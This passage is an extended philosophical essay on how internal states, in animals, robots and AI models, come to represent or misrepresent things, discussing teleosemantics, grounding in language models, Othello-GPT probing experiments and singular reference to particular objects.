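Mark Bickhard raises a different objection, which *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) develops. The objection is that the history of selection lies outside the system, so it can have no causal effect inside it, and only an outside observer could know it. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose that a state is supposed to indicate snakes and not ropes if the system itself could discover that it had mistaken a rope for a snake. In their small simulated network, seeing something white turns on a state for salt. If the thing then doesn't taste salty, an error unit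 turns on and suppresses that state. An ordinary image classifier has no such expectations. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, they argue, it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it detected wrinkles and the wrinkles were there. By that standard, D is correct about the lamp unless the system also has expectations about apples that it could find to be false when the arm picks up the lamp.

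The complaint about observers seems mistaken, since whether a banknote is counterfeit depends on who printed it, even if nobody ever finds out. The complaint about causal work is harder to dismiss, because two networks with the same weights respond identically to the same images, whatever their histories.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp while he is standing in it and destroys his body. By coincidence, the lightning also turns a nearby dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. But neither evolution nor learning produced Swampman, so on the usual teleosemantic theory none of its states is about anything when it first appears.

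There is a machine version. A faulty program fills a file with random numbers, and they happen to match the weights of the trained apple detector. A robot running on them would collect apples just as well, but its D state would have no function and could not be wrong about the lamp. (An ordinary copy of the trained weights is another matter, since it has those weights because of the training.)

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman lacks such content. They aim to explain what representation is in the actual world, much as chemists explained what water is. A liquid that merely looked like water would not refute the chemists. Many other philosophers think that physical replicas can have thoughts about different things, for instance because their surroundings differ. A defender of Millikan and Neander's view can also allow Swampman a second kind of content that depends only on its internal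 make-up.

This is consistent, but it means we can't use content to explain what the random robot does, even though the explanation seems as good as it was for the trained one. On Shea's account, however, Swampman would begin to acquire content as the effects of its behaviour stabilised that behaviour, and the random robot could too if it received feedback.

Another response is to ignore history and define a part's function as its contribution to what the whole system does now, as Robert Cummins proposed in 1975. Swampman would then have functions immediately. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if a part's function is just something it is disposed to do, it can't have a function it is unable to perform. The robot is disposed to reach for apples and lamps alike, so the disjunction problem returns. Some philosophers therefore define malfunction as statistically unusual performance,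 but reaching for a lamp would not be unusual in a house with enough lamps.

### Structural resemblance

A map can be accurate because the distances among its marks match the distances among the streets. Some philosophers think that internal states get their content in the same way, from *structural resemblance*. In his later work, Cummins combines this view with a distinction between a state's content and its *target*, the thing the state is used to represent on a given occasion. If someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat, the target is the paper, the content is *cat*, and the error is the mismatch between them.

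D by itself is only on or off, so it has almost no structure to compare with anything. William Ramsey goes further and denies that mere detectors are representations, so on his view D is neither right nor wrong about the lamp. His example, according to Dolega's *Moderate Predictive Processing*, is the immune system, which responds reliably to infections although nobody thinks antibodies represent them.

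Suppose the engineer replaces D with a model containing several linked variables. One stands for the kind of thing on the shelf, and others for its colour, its weight when lifted, its temperature, and how soft it will be in a month. The links match how apples behave, not how lamps do, since lamps get hot and never soften. When the robot uses this part of the model for the lamp on the shelf at dusk, the lamp is the target but the content is *apple*, so the model is wrong.

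Paweł Gładziejewski argues that generative models resemble maps in this way. Besides matching the terrain, a map guides its user's actions, can be used when the place is out of sight, and lets the user discover that it is wrong. He thinks that generative models have all these features. (Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy, who also defend structural resemblance, measure the mismatch statistically.)

The standard objection, which Ramsey himself raises, is that a model resembles too many things for resemblance alone to settle what it represents. Three variables in a row, each making the next more likely, match rain, wet roads and accidents as well as they match sunshine, melting snow and floods. A model that fits apples badly will probably fit something else better, so its errors about apples could be true of that other thing. Resemblance also holds in both directions, yet a street that resembles its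 map does not represent it.

Defenders reply that a resemblance can give a state content only if the system *exploits* it. The activity of place cells in a rat's brain, for example, matches the layout of its surroundings, and the rat appears to rely on that match in planning where to go. Requiring exploitation excludes most accidental resemblances. But if "exploits" just means that the system's behaviour now depends on the resemblance, the theory still needs something to make one use correct and another a mistake. If it means that evolution or training adapted the system to use the resemblance, the theory needs functions and faces the Swampman objection again.

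The accounts give these verdicts on the robot:

| Account | What fixes the content | Content | Is it wrong about the lamp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | What D correlates with best | Apple or lamp, or more | No |
| Dretske's learning period | What triggered D in training | Apple, though Fodor disputes this | Yes, if it is "apple" |
| Fodor | The cause on which the others depend | Apple, if the network can separate the two; otherwise neither | Yes, or no verdict |
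| Millikan | What the arm needs in order to succeed | Apple | Yes |
| Neander | What the network has the function of responding to | Red and roundish | No |
| Shea | What explains success at the task | Apple, or perhaps red fruit | Yes |
| Structural resemblance | The structure that the system exploits | None for D alone; apple for the richer model | No verdict for D; yes for the model |

Millikan and Shea can count the lamp as an error because training depended on apples reaching the bowl as well as on images. The good and harmful lights in Li and Zhang's machine are comparable to the apples and could give its states functions. But those functions would come from what the good lights do for the machine, not from prediction alone.

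### Information, usability and use

Scientists who study brains and networks seldom choose among these theories before they call something a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort scientific practice into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. Machine-learning researchers often use the word this way when they call a hidden layer's activity a representation of the input. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to one of the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. A common test is whether a simple decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can extract the information. At Level 3, the state must affect what happens downstream, which researchers usually test by intervening on it.

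Baker and colleagues use prism glasses to show what Level 1 leaves out. The glasses flip the image, so the wearer reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where things are. Level 1 gives no grounds for calling her visual states wrong, because flipping an image destroys no information and those states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

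Misrepresentation first appears at Level 2. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with electrical outlets that look like faces. Suppose these outlets produce exactly the same activity as real faces in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. (The study that supplied the pictures actually found differences.) At Level 1, the activity correctly represents "face or face-like object". At Level 2, if a researcher assumes that the task is to identify other people, the response to an outlet is an error.

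Error can also arise when information is present in a format the brain can't use. The patterns for faces and outlets might differ, but not in a way that lets a simple decoder tell them apart. If the brain can use only simple decoders, their mistakes count as misrepresentations, even though the patterns contain the information needed to avoid them.

At Level 3, researchers can trace a particular mistake to the state that caused it. When a robot hand closes on nothing, they can look for the state that had the same effect it would have had if an object were there. Baker and colleagues also describe *misuse* at this level, again using the example of prism glasses. The wearer's visual system contains usable information about where the object is, but it guides reaching in a way that no longer suits the flipped image.

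This scheme helps locate the disagreement about the lamp but doesn't resolve it. At Level 2 the researcher assumes the goal, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 offers no way to settle disputes about which goal is right. Causal evidence isn't enough either. Researchers have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls snapping, but they still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects", much as Millikan and Neander do.

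### Combining function and resemblance

*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann 2024) uses both functions and resemblance to explain content in predictive systems. It applies this account to *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain contains a stack of generative models. Each model predicts the activity of the one below, and the lowest predicts sensory input. Prediction errors travel up the stack, and each model adjusts to account for the errors it receives and passes on those it can't account for.

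The models get their content from resemblance. When a rat has learned to press a lever for food, its model assigns probabilities to what the rat will see and feel if a lever is there, and these probabilities match how levers affect its senses. The links between the model's variables for the lever and for food match the effect of pressing the lever. The model's *priors*, the probabilities it assigns before new evidence comes in, match how often the rat encounters working levers.

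The predictions and errors passed between models get their content from their functions, as signals do in Millikan's theory. One model sends a signal and another adjusts to it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. The signal's content is the condition that must hold for the receiver's response to succeed. A prediction can be about an outside object, such as a lever, while an error signal is about the prediction and represents how far off it was.

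In Pain and Mann's example, someone wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. She turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair. Until then, the signals in her brain represent that a sinister figure is there, and they are false because there are only clothes there. Their treatment of action is less intuitive. Before a rat presses a lever, its brain predicts the sensations of a pressed lever, and the rat moves to make the prediction come true. Pain and Mann call the prediction a misrepresentation until the rat succeeds, though they allow that it might instead be a true prediction about the near future.

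Pain and Mann hold that higher models can inform lower ones, even though the lower ones are closer to the senses. They compare a higher model to a housebound analyst who receives letters from many forgetful servants and in time can know more than any of them. They also distinguish what gives a model its content from what keeps it accurate. This is their answer to the worry that the account is circular, since error signals are about predictions and yet help to make the models accurate. They suggest that inborn structure could give the brain's models some content before any signalling begins. A network that starts with random weights has little such structure, so on this view its models would acquire most of their content only as training made them resemble something.

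It is harder to say what function the models themselves have. Pain and Mann hold that a model has at least the function of reducing prediction error. Following Hohwy, they argue that reducing error also increases the information the model carries about the world, so reducing error and representing the world accurately are in practice the same function. But they concede in a footnote that reducing error sometimes makes a model less accurate, as in illusions.

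In these exceptions, whether the model has failed depends on which of the two functions it has. According to the table, an apple is more than six times as likely as the lamp when D is on. "Apple" may therefore be the best hypothesis for reducing expected error, even on an evening when the lamp is there. Choosing it that evening is a failure if the model's function is to match what is on the shelf, but not if its function is only to reduce error.

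In Pain and Mann's main example, that further function has a natural source, because the rat gets food only by pressing a real lever. A network that learns only by predicting its next input gets no reward beyond successful prediction. Training can still give its states functions, but whether those functions concern anything beyond the input is an open question.

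## Whether a predictive state is about its input or the outside world

A video predictor learns only by comparing predicted pixels with actual ones. If one of its internal states comes to vary with the position of a rolling ball, that state also varies with the position of a round patch in the image, so it could be about the ball or only about the patch. Philosophers call this the *distality problem*. The ball is the *distal* (far) cause of the state, and the pattern of pixels is the *proximal* (near) cause.

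The disjunction problem involved apples and lamps, which can stand in the same place on the shelf. Here the candidates for what the state is about lie along a single causal chain, from the apple to the light it reflects, then to the pixels and the signals inside the machine. If the apple detector's state D means "there is a red, roundish patch in the image", D is correct even when a lamp, a photograph of an apple or a camera fault produces that patch, so hardly anything would count as a perceptual mistake.

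Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects and their properties, not light waves or retinal images. That seems right for people, but for a machine it needs an argument. Li and Zhang's machine receives only lights. Even if every group of lights has an outside cause, something must make the machine's state about that cause rather than the lights.

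### How far out does content reach?

A theory that looks only at information favours the near end of the chain. If an object *O* can affect a state *S* only by way of the input *X*, then

$$I(S;O)\le I(S;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality, and it holds however the network was trained. In the invented figures for the apple detector, D carried 0.73 bits of information about whether an apple or the lamp was on the shelf. But the trained network always responds to the same image in the same way, so anyone who knows the image knows whether D is on. With D on 34 per cent of the time, that amounts to 0.93 bits. By this measure, D is about the image. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent informational theories do assign content at the wrong distance, and they blame the theories'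 exclusive reliance on information.

For Neander, what a state is about depends on what its producer has the function of responding to, and she adds a condition about means and ends. A frog's visual system responds to a pattern on the retina as a means of responding to the small dark thing in front of it, not the other way around, so the state is about the thing.

This reasoning can assign a state content that is too remote from its input. Suppose toads need potassium and evolved to catch red insects because red ones are rich in it. The toad's visual system then responds to redness as a means of responding to potassium, so by the same reasoning its state should mean "potassium". It seems more natural to say that the toad sees something red.

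Schulte appeals to *perceptual constancy*, the ability to respond in the same way to a property of an object while the input varies. A toad can recognise a red insect in bright or dim light, near or far, so its response stays the same across many retinal patterns. This would also exclude potassium from what the toad's state represents, because the toad can detect potassium only through redness.

### Constancy in a video predictor

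Suppose the brightness of a patch in an image equals the fraction of light the surface reflects multiplied by the strength of the light. A white ball that reflects 0.8 of the light has a brightness of 80 in full light of strength 100, and 40 in a shadow of strength 50. A grey ball that reflects 0.4 also has a brightness of 40 in full light. The ball's pixels alone are therefore not enough to determine whether it is a white ball in shadow or a grey one in full light.

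Suppose the ball is beside a box that reflects half the light that hits it. The box has a brightness of 50 in full light and 25 in shadow, so in either light the white ball is 1.6 times as bright as the box and the grey ball is 0.8 times as bright. If a network computes this ratio, the resulting state stays the same when the white ball's pixels drop from 80 to 40, but differs between the white and grey balls when their pixels are identical. Learning the ratio helps a video predictor when the ball is about to roll out of the shadow, because the ball's next brightness depends on its surface as well as its present brightness.

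The constancy proposal doesn't settle the question, because the ratio is also a property of the image. The state could still represent a *relation* among pixels, since constancy rules out only simple proximal contents, such as "brightness 40". If someone repaints the box so that it reflects only 0.4 of the light, the ratio rises to 2. A network that still treats the box as reflecting half the light will then be in the state that normally goes with a perfectly white ball (0.5 × 2 = 1). That state is illusory if it is about the ball's surface, but accurate if it is about the ratio.

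The case for outside content is stronger when the ball has rolled behind the box, because no part of the current image corresponds to it. The network's state can be described as being about the ball ("the ball is behind the box, moving right") or about other frames ("a round patch vanished at the left edge of the box and will appear at the right edge in six frames"). The description in terms of frames has to change with the width of the box and the speed of the ball, while the description in terms of the ball stays the same. If content is meant to explain how the network works with new boxes, the description in terms of the ball explains it better. I think this is a reason to prefer that description, but it doesn't prove that the state is about the ball.

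Neander's condition concerns what a system responds to as a means of responding to something else. The frog responds to light as a means of responding to prey, but a video predictor responds to the ball, if it does, as a means of predicting pixels, since its training rewards nothing else. This doesn't show that the predictor's state is about pixels. A heart has the function of pumping blood even though pumping is only a means of delivering oxygen, and a state could likewise have the function of tracking balls as a means of predicting frames. But tracking round patches is also a means of predicting frames, so a further reason is needed to say that the state is about the ball rather than the patches.

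### The dictionary and the octopus

Text-only language models are further from the world, because their input is text that people wrote. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people take them to mean. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters, so she never learns what any of them refer to.

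Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a similar thought experiment about language models in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. A castaway may find its replies sensible, but the octopus seems to mean nothing by "coconut" because it has only ever encountered the word as a signal.

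Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reject this conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first circulated in 2023). Bender and Koller had expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that current models often answer such questions plausibly, and they change the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. This removes one piece of evidence against the octopus and isolates the question of whether even flawless messages could fail to be about coconuts.

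Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether a model's states and outputs refer to things, and leave open whether it understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), replying to the first version of their argument, asks why reference matters if it isn't evidence of understanding, since models might be just as successful without referring to anything. In a 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an account of content should explain how errors are possible, identify which states carry the content, and help predict what happens when someone changes those states. A model could have content that plays this role without understanding any language.

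### Five kinds of grounding and two conditions

Researchers use "grounding" for several relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
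| Epistemic | Entries about dogs in a store of knowledge |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, whose own connection to the world still has to be explained. Harnad's sensorimotor solution has this problem, because a stored image of a dog needs a connection to dogs as much as the word does. The main exception is a word like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences it allows. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts the distinction and focuses on how referential and relational grounding bear on each other.

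Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for reference from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

The information condition is easier to meet. What people write about dogs depends partly on what dogs do, so text about dogs carries information about dogs. That information reaches a model through other people, but so does most of what anyone knows about enriched uranium. Few of us have been near any, yet our thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models, unlike people, depend entirely on such indirect links.

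For the function condition they offer two routes, and they are much more confident about the route through preference training.

### Preference training

A model that has learned to predict text usually goes through further training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the procedure makes the preferred answers more likely. One method, direct preference optimisation, reduces this quantity for each pair:

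$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer to the question, and π₀ is the probability before this training. The preferred answer is *y_w* and the rejected answer is *y_l*. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts.

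Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia, and the judge prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". At the start both fractions are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the probability of "Canberra" doubles and that of "Sydney" halves, the bracket becomes 1.39. With β at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when judges prefer answers because they are true, training keeps the states that help the model produce true answers, and does so because those states carry information about the world. The states thereby acquire the function of tracking facts. They can fail at this function, so a model that often states falsehoods can still have states about the world. They have this function only for subjects where the judges rewarded accuracy.

 

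Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that preference training, a "relatively marginal procedure", could hardly determine whether a model has intentionality, since it isn't what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether an output is impressive is a separate question from whether it means anything. Simple animals, for example, have meaningful states but do nothing impressive with them.

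A harder problem is that the formula contains no term for Australia. Facts about Australia affect the training only through the judge who marked "Canberra" as better. If judges share a false belief, training rewards the false answer just as strongly. So one could say that the states have the function of tracking what judges will approve. This raises the distality problem again, with the judge's approval as the near cause and the fact as the far one. One would have to reply that judges were *supposed* to reward truth, or that their approval usually depended on it. That reply is stronger where judges looked the answers up than where they relied on an impression.

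### Pre-training alone

The other route uses only the original training on text. The argument is that tracking the world is an efficient way to predict words. If there are 1,000 possible situations and 10,000 ways of describing each, a network could memorise all 10 million descriptions, or it could learn the situations and the ways of describing them separately, which takes only 11,000 items. Training should favour the smaller solution, and so produce internal states that stand for situations.

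Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next word the model's *proximate* function, and suggest that tracking the world can be an *ultimate* function that prediction serves. In pre-training, though, tracking the world seems to serve prediction, as it does in the video predictor. The model's states might still have the function of tracking the world.

Efficiency also doesn't guarantee that the hidden variable is the fact itself. If most people who write about the Great Wall of China believe that it is visible from the Moon, their belief predicts their sentences better than the fact does. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore expect this route to work only in limited domains, such as board games, where the rules tightly constrain the text.

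They illustrate the difference between the routes with an imaginary case. One model goes through pre-training and preference training. Another goes through only pre-training and, by luck, ends up with exactly the same weights. The two models would behave identically, but any states that refer to something because of preference training in the first model would lack that reference in the second.

A camera or a robot body doesn't automatically make a model's states about the outside world. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, is rewarded only for correct matches, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states are about anything beyond the pictures and captions. SayCan uses a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody retrained the language model on the robot's successes and failures, so its states didn't come to refer to anything new. Newer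 systems learn from images, language and movements together. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training keeps some of these systems' states because they help the system change its surroundings as intended.

### Borrowed contact with the world

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) responds to a 2025 draft of the argument. Cojocariu accepts that training selects some states over others, but thinks it selects for the wrong thing. A frog is corrected by the world itself, because it goes hungry if its detector fires at shadows, while a language model is corrected only for its text. Human judges do apply standards of truth, but those standards depend on the judges' own contact with the world, and the model has such contact only through them.

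A system's states may be about outside objects even if their purpose is borrowed from someone else. A truffle dog learns to find truffles because its owner, who wants them, rewards it. The dog doesn't want the truffles, but its states are still about them. The dog can also smell the truffles, however, and Cojocariu's other main complaint is that a language model has no such present contact with objects. A fly controls a frog's detector as it happens, and the firing stops when the fly is gone. Fires helped to cause a language model's weights, because people who had met fires wrote about them, but no present fire controls the model's states. He calls the model's relation to fire causal ancestry, as opposed to causal coupling.

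His example is a group of settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers start using "outside" differently because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text. This shows that the model isn't coupled to Mars, but its states could still be about something, just as a map of Earth carried to Mars is still a map of Earth. If reference required coupling, nobody could think about an ancient city that had left no trace in their surroundings except books.

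Cojocariu also compares the models to pictures. A photograph of a cat preserves the structure of the scene, and a cat caused it, but in his view it doesn't refer to the cat. Many people would say that it is at least a photograph *of* that cat. His comparison does refute the view that matching structure is enough for reference, because a computer-generated picture can match just as well when no real cat was involved in producing it.

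In a comment on the 2026 summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks how the argument would exclude a simple industrial controller, such as one that holds a temperature steady. Engineers also tune its internal states to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller's states have content, since they separate content from understanding and allow very simple systems to have it, but this would make reference a modest achievement.

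### Reading a board out of a network

The claim that pre-training produces states about a game can be partly tested. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million computer-generated games of Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without the rules or a picture of the board, yet only about 0.01 per cent of the moves it predicted were illegal.

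To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used *probes*. A probe is a small separate model, trained here to predict from the network's activations whether a given square is black, white or empty. The probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time on games they had not been trained on, compared with about 26 per cent for probes on an untrained network.

These probes were themselves small networks, so they may have computed the board position themselves. Simpler probes that only took weighted sums did badly. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the network encodes squares as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. The simple probes succeed with those labels.

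Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a network stores two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its predictions depend only on *a*. If *b* happens to equal the number of discs on the board, a probe can still read off that number without error.

An intervention can directly test whether the network uses its encoding of the board. The researcher changes the activations so that they encode a different board, leaves the list of moves unchanged, and checks whether the predictions change to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on an experiment of this kind by Nanda and colleagues, who flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine" and found that the predicted moves changed accordingly. In 1,000 earlier tests by Li and colleagues, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 2.68 squares without the intervention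 and 0.12 with it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so the states can't just be labels for lists of moves the network has memorised.

This is good evidence that the network uses an internal board, but weaker evidence that its states are about anything beyond the input, because in Othello the list of moves completely determines the board. A program generated the games, so there may never have been a physical board. Suppose two people play with real discs, and the first player moves to d3 but someone writes down c4. The network's state will match the written list, not the board on the table. Whether that is an error depends on whether the state is about the list or the board, and training on error-free lists does not settle that.

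### Maps and patchworks

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 language models the names of places and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For places around the world, the probes on the largest model accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in location. Probes for dates, such as when historical figures died, also did well. Unlike the state of an Othello board, a city's position isn't fixed by the words in the prompt, so these states correlate with something outside the input. But the researchers used the true coordinates to train the probes, and decoding the information doesn't show how the model uses it.

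Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) later found that good predictions can rest on a poor map. They trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, and the networks nearly always proposed legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the turns implied, it included impossible streets, some running over others. In one test, closing 1 per cent of the streets cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100 per cent to about 67 per cent.

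Vafa and colleagues returned to Othello in 2025, giving a trained network a little further training to output the whole board. The board it produced was often wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. This suggests that the network had grouped together boards that allow the same moves, which is all that predicting the next move requires. The finding makes "the network has a model of the board" too simple a description of what it learned. It doesn't contradict the results of the earlier interventions, since a network can use information about individual squares and still generalise mainly by legal moves.

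A patchwork of rules can still be about the outside world. Someone who knows only a few routes through a city has beliefs about its streets, even though they get lost when one is closed. But the patchwork undermines the argument from efficiency, which depends on the assumption that the most efficient way to predict the text would follow the structure of the world the text describes.

### Surprise at impossible events

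Psychologists test what infants expect by showing them events that seem impossible, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and measuring how long they look. Researchers can test video models similarly, by measuring prediction error instead of looking time. They show a model two clips that differ only in whether the event is physically possible. The model passes if its error is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

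Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. It scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a set of clips about whether objects persist, keep their shape and move continuously. Models that predict pixels, and language models with vision, scored much closer to chance. V-JEPA predicts how its own encoder would represent the hidden part, rather than the pixels, so it can leave out details such as the exact flicker of leaves. Its training signal is even further from the outside object than a pixel is, yet its predictions follow objects better. The distance between the training signal and the object therefore seems a poor guide to what the resulting states track.

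The success was also limited. Most of the models tested on IntPhys 2, a harder set of clips released later in 2025, scored around chance, while people were almost always right.

High error when a ball vanishes shows that the model predicted something would continue, but without an intervention it is hard to say which internal state carried that prediction. The test also can't show whether the prediction was about the ball or its image. The IntPhys clips are computer graphics, so a ball that vanishes in one has ceased to exist, to the extent that it existed at all. A film of a conjuror could contain the same frames while the ball was hidden in his sleeve. V-JEPA's error would be the same in both cases, but its prediction could be wrong about an actual ball only in the conjuror's case.

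## How a state picks out one particular object

Suppose a conjuror hides a ball in his sleeve, then puts a duplicate on the table. Someone in the audience who thinks "there's a ball on the table again" is right, but if she thinks "the same ball is back", she is wrong. Any ball on the table would make the first thought true, while the second is about one particular ball.

Philosophers say that a thought about one particular object has *singular content*. The apple detector's state D doesn't have it. On the most generous reading, D means that there is an apple on the shelf, and any apple there would make that true. This is enough information for filling a fruit bowl, but not for bringing someone the apple she has already bitten into.

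### Two apples, swapped unseen

On Monday a robot looks at a red apple on the shelf from several sides, lifts it and puts it back. Overnight a visitor takes this apple, A, and leaves another, B, in the same spot. The robot's sensors can't distinguish the two. On Tuesday the robot looks at B, lifts it and squeezes it, and everything it predicts comes true.

The robot's state is true on both days if it means "there is a red apple here", but false on Tuesday if it means "yesterday's apple is here". We can't tell which it means from the robot's record of successful predictions, because the record would have been the same if nobody had touched A.

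This is a problem for Li and Zhang, who hold that signals which predict each other define a specific outside object. The apple's look predicts its weight on both days, but apple A caused those signals on Monday and apple B caused them on Tuesday. By "specific object" they may mean only a specific kind of object, as their rectangle example suggests, and that is enough for a state that means "there is a red apple there". But then prediction hasn't given the machine a state about one particular apple.

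Recalling Monday's signals wouldn't help. They are connected to A because A caused them, but the machine would make the same predictions if B had caused them.

The robot might still discover the swap, for instance from a security recording. But the recording would show a mistake only if the robot's state had been about A, because a robot that represented only "an apple here" would have nothing to correct.

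### Whatever fits the description

One proposal is that a state is about whatever fits a description it contains. If someone replaces red apple A with red apple B overnight, "the red apple on the shelf" fits A on Monday and B on Tuesday. A robot's longer description, "the apple I lifted on Monday evening", fits only A, so the swap alone doesn't refute the proposal. But P. F. Strawson pointed out in 1959 that some distant region of the universe might duplicate ours exactly, and then even the longest purely general description would fit two things. The robot can specify which one it means with words like "I" and "here", but these don't seem to work by description.

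Relying on descriptions also seems to make some illusions count as hallucinations. If the woman mistakes the red lamp on the shelf for an apple, nothing fits the description "the apple on the shelf". She would then be hallucinating an apple, but intuitively she is seeing the lamp and misperceiving it. A looser description, "the red thing on the shelf", would pick out the lamp, but not if she were also wrong about its colour or place.

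A description can also fit the wrong thing. Suppose someone sees a red fish in a mirror, and a second red fish is hidden behind the glass, exactly where the first appears to be. The description "the red fish in that place" fits the hidden fish, but she sees the reflected one. H. P. Grice used a similar case with pillars in 1961. John Searle proposed adding "the thing causing this very experience" to the description. That picks out the reflected fish, but only because of the causal relation, and it requires even a simple perceptual state to represent itself and its cause.

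### Causal contact

On a causal theory, a state is about the object that caused it in the right way, even if it describes that object incorrectly. Monday's memory is about A and Tuesday's perception is about B. If the robot judges that A and B are the same apple, its judgement is false, even if no test ever reveals the error.

Saul Kripke developed the best-known causal picture of how names refer, in which someone names a thing and others pick up the name from earlier users, intending to use it for the same thing. Gareth Evans objected in 1973 that a name can come to refer to a different thing without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but after Marco Polo misunderstood the name, Europeans began using it for the island. Evans proposed that a name is associated with a body of information and refers to the dominant source of that information.

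If the robot keeps one file for "my apple", Evans's idea implies that the file can gradually shift from being about A to being about B. On Tuesday most of the information in it still comes from A. After a month of looking at B, most of it comes from B, and in between there may be no definite answer as to which apple the file is about. In his later work Evans also required a thinker to know *which* thing she is thinking about, for example by being able to locate it. A stored pattern would then not count as a thought about A just because A caused it.

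### Indexes and object files

Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that vision has a more basic way to pick things out. In experiments that he and Ron Storm published in 1988, a viewer sees a set of identical shapes on a screen. A few flash to mark them as targets, then all the shapes move unpredictably, and the viewer has to identify the targets when they stop. People can usually follow about four. They can't be doing it by appearance, since the shapes look alike. Pylyshyn and Storm also calculated that a single focus of attention couldn't visit the targets fast enough to keep a list of their positions up to date. Pylyshyn concluded that vision has a handful of *visual indexes*, which stick to things as they move and don't depend on a description of them.

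Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs added the *object file*, which stores information about the object. In their experiments, letters appeared briefly in two boxes, the boxes moved, and one letter reappeared. People named the letter faster when it was in its original box, which suggests that they had stored it in that box's file. A file can stay open while its contents change, as when onlookers decide that something in the sky is a bird and then that it is a plane.

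This accounts naturally for the lamp. An index attaches to the lamp, and the file contains the label "apple", so the state is about the lamp because of the index and inaccurate because of the file. An index is little help with the swapped apples, because it lasts only while the robot visually tracks the object or briefly loses sight of it behind an obstacle. If the robot reopens Monday's file on Tuesday because something similar is in the same place, it is again relying on a match.

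Even successful tracking may not preserve each target's identity. In later experiments, Pylyshyn gave each target its own label. People who could still pick out the targets at the end often couldn't say which was which.

### When there is no object

The three accounts differ most when the shelf is empty and the woman hallucinates an apple. On the description account, her state still has its full content, "there is a red apple on the shelf", but that content is false. This explains why hallucinating can seem just like seeing.

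On the causal account, when a woman hallucinates an apple, there is no apple for her state to be about. Evans concluded that in such a case a person may believe she is having a thought about a particular thing when there is no such thought to have. On Susanna Schellenberg's less drastic view, the woman uses the same ability to single things out that she uses when she sees, but it fails, and the content has a gap where an apple would have been. Tyler Burge similarly separates the part of a perceptual state that picks something out from the part that attributes properties, such as being red. The state can still attribute properties when it fails to pick anything out, so he can call the hallucination inaccurate even though it is not about any individual.

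In a tracking system, camera noise can look enough like an apple that the software opens a file, enters "red, 7 cm wide", and predicts where the supposed apple will go. Engineers call this a ghost track. Many trackers don't confirm a track until several detections in a row support it, which removes most ghosts. But a ghost that survives has a file in the same format as a real object's, so the format doesn't show whether the object exists.

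### Anchoring a symbol to a thing

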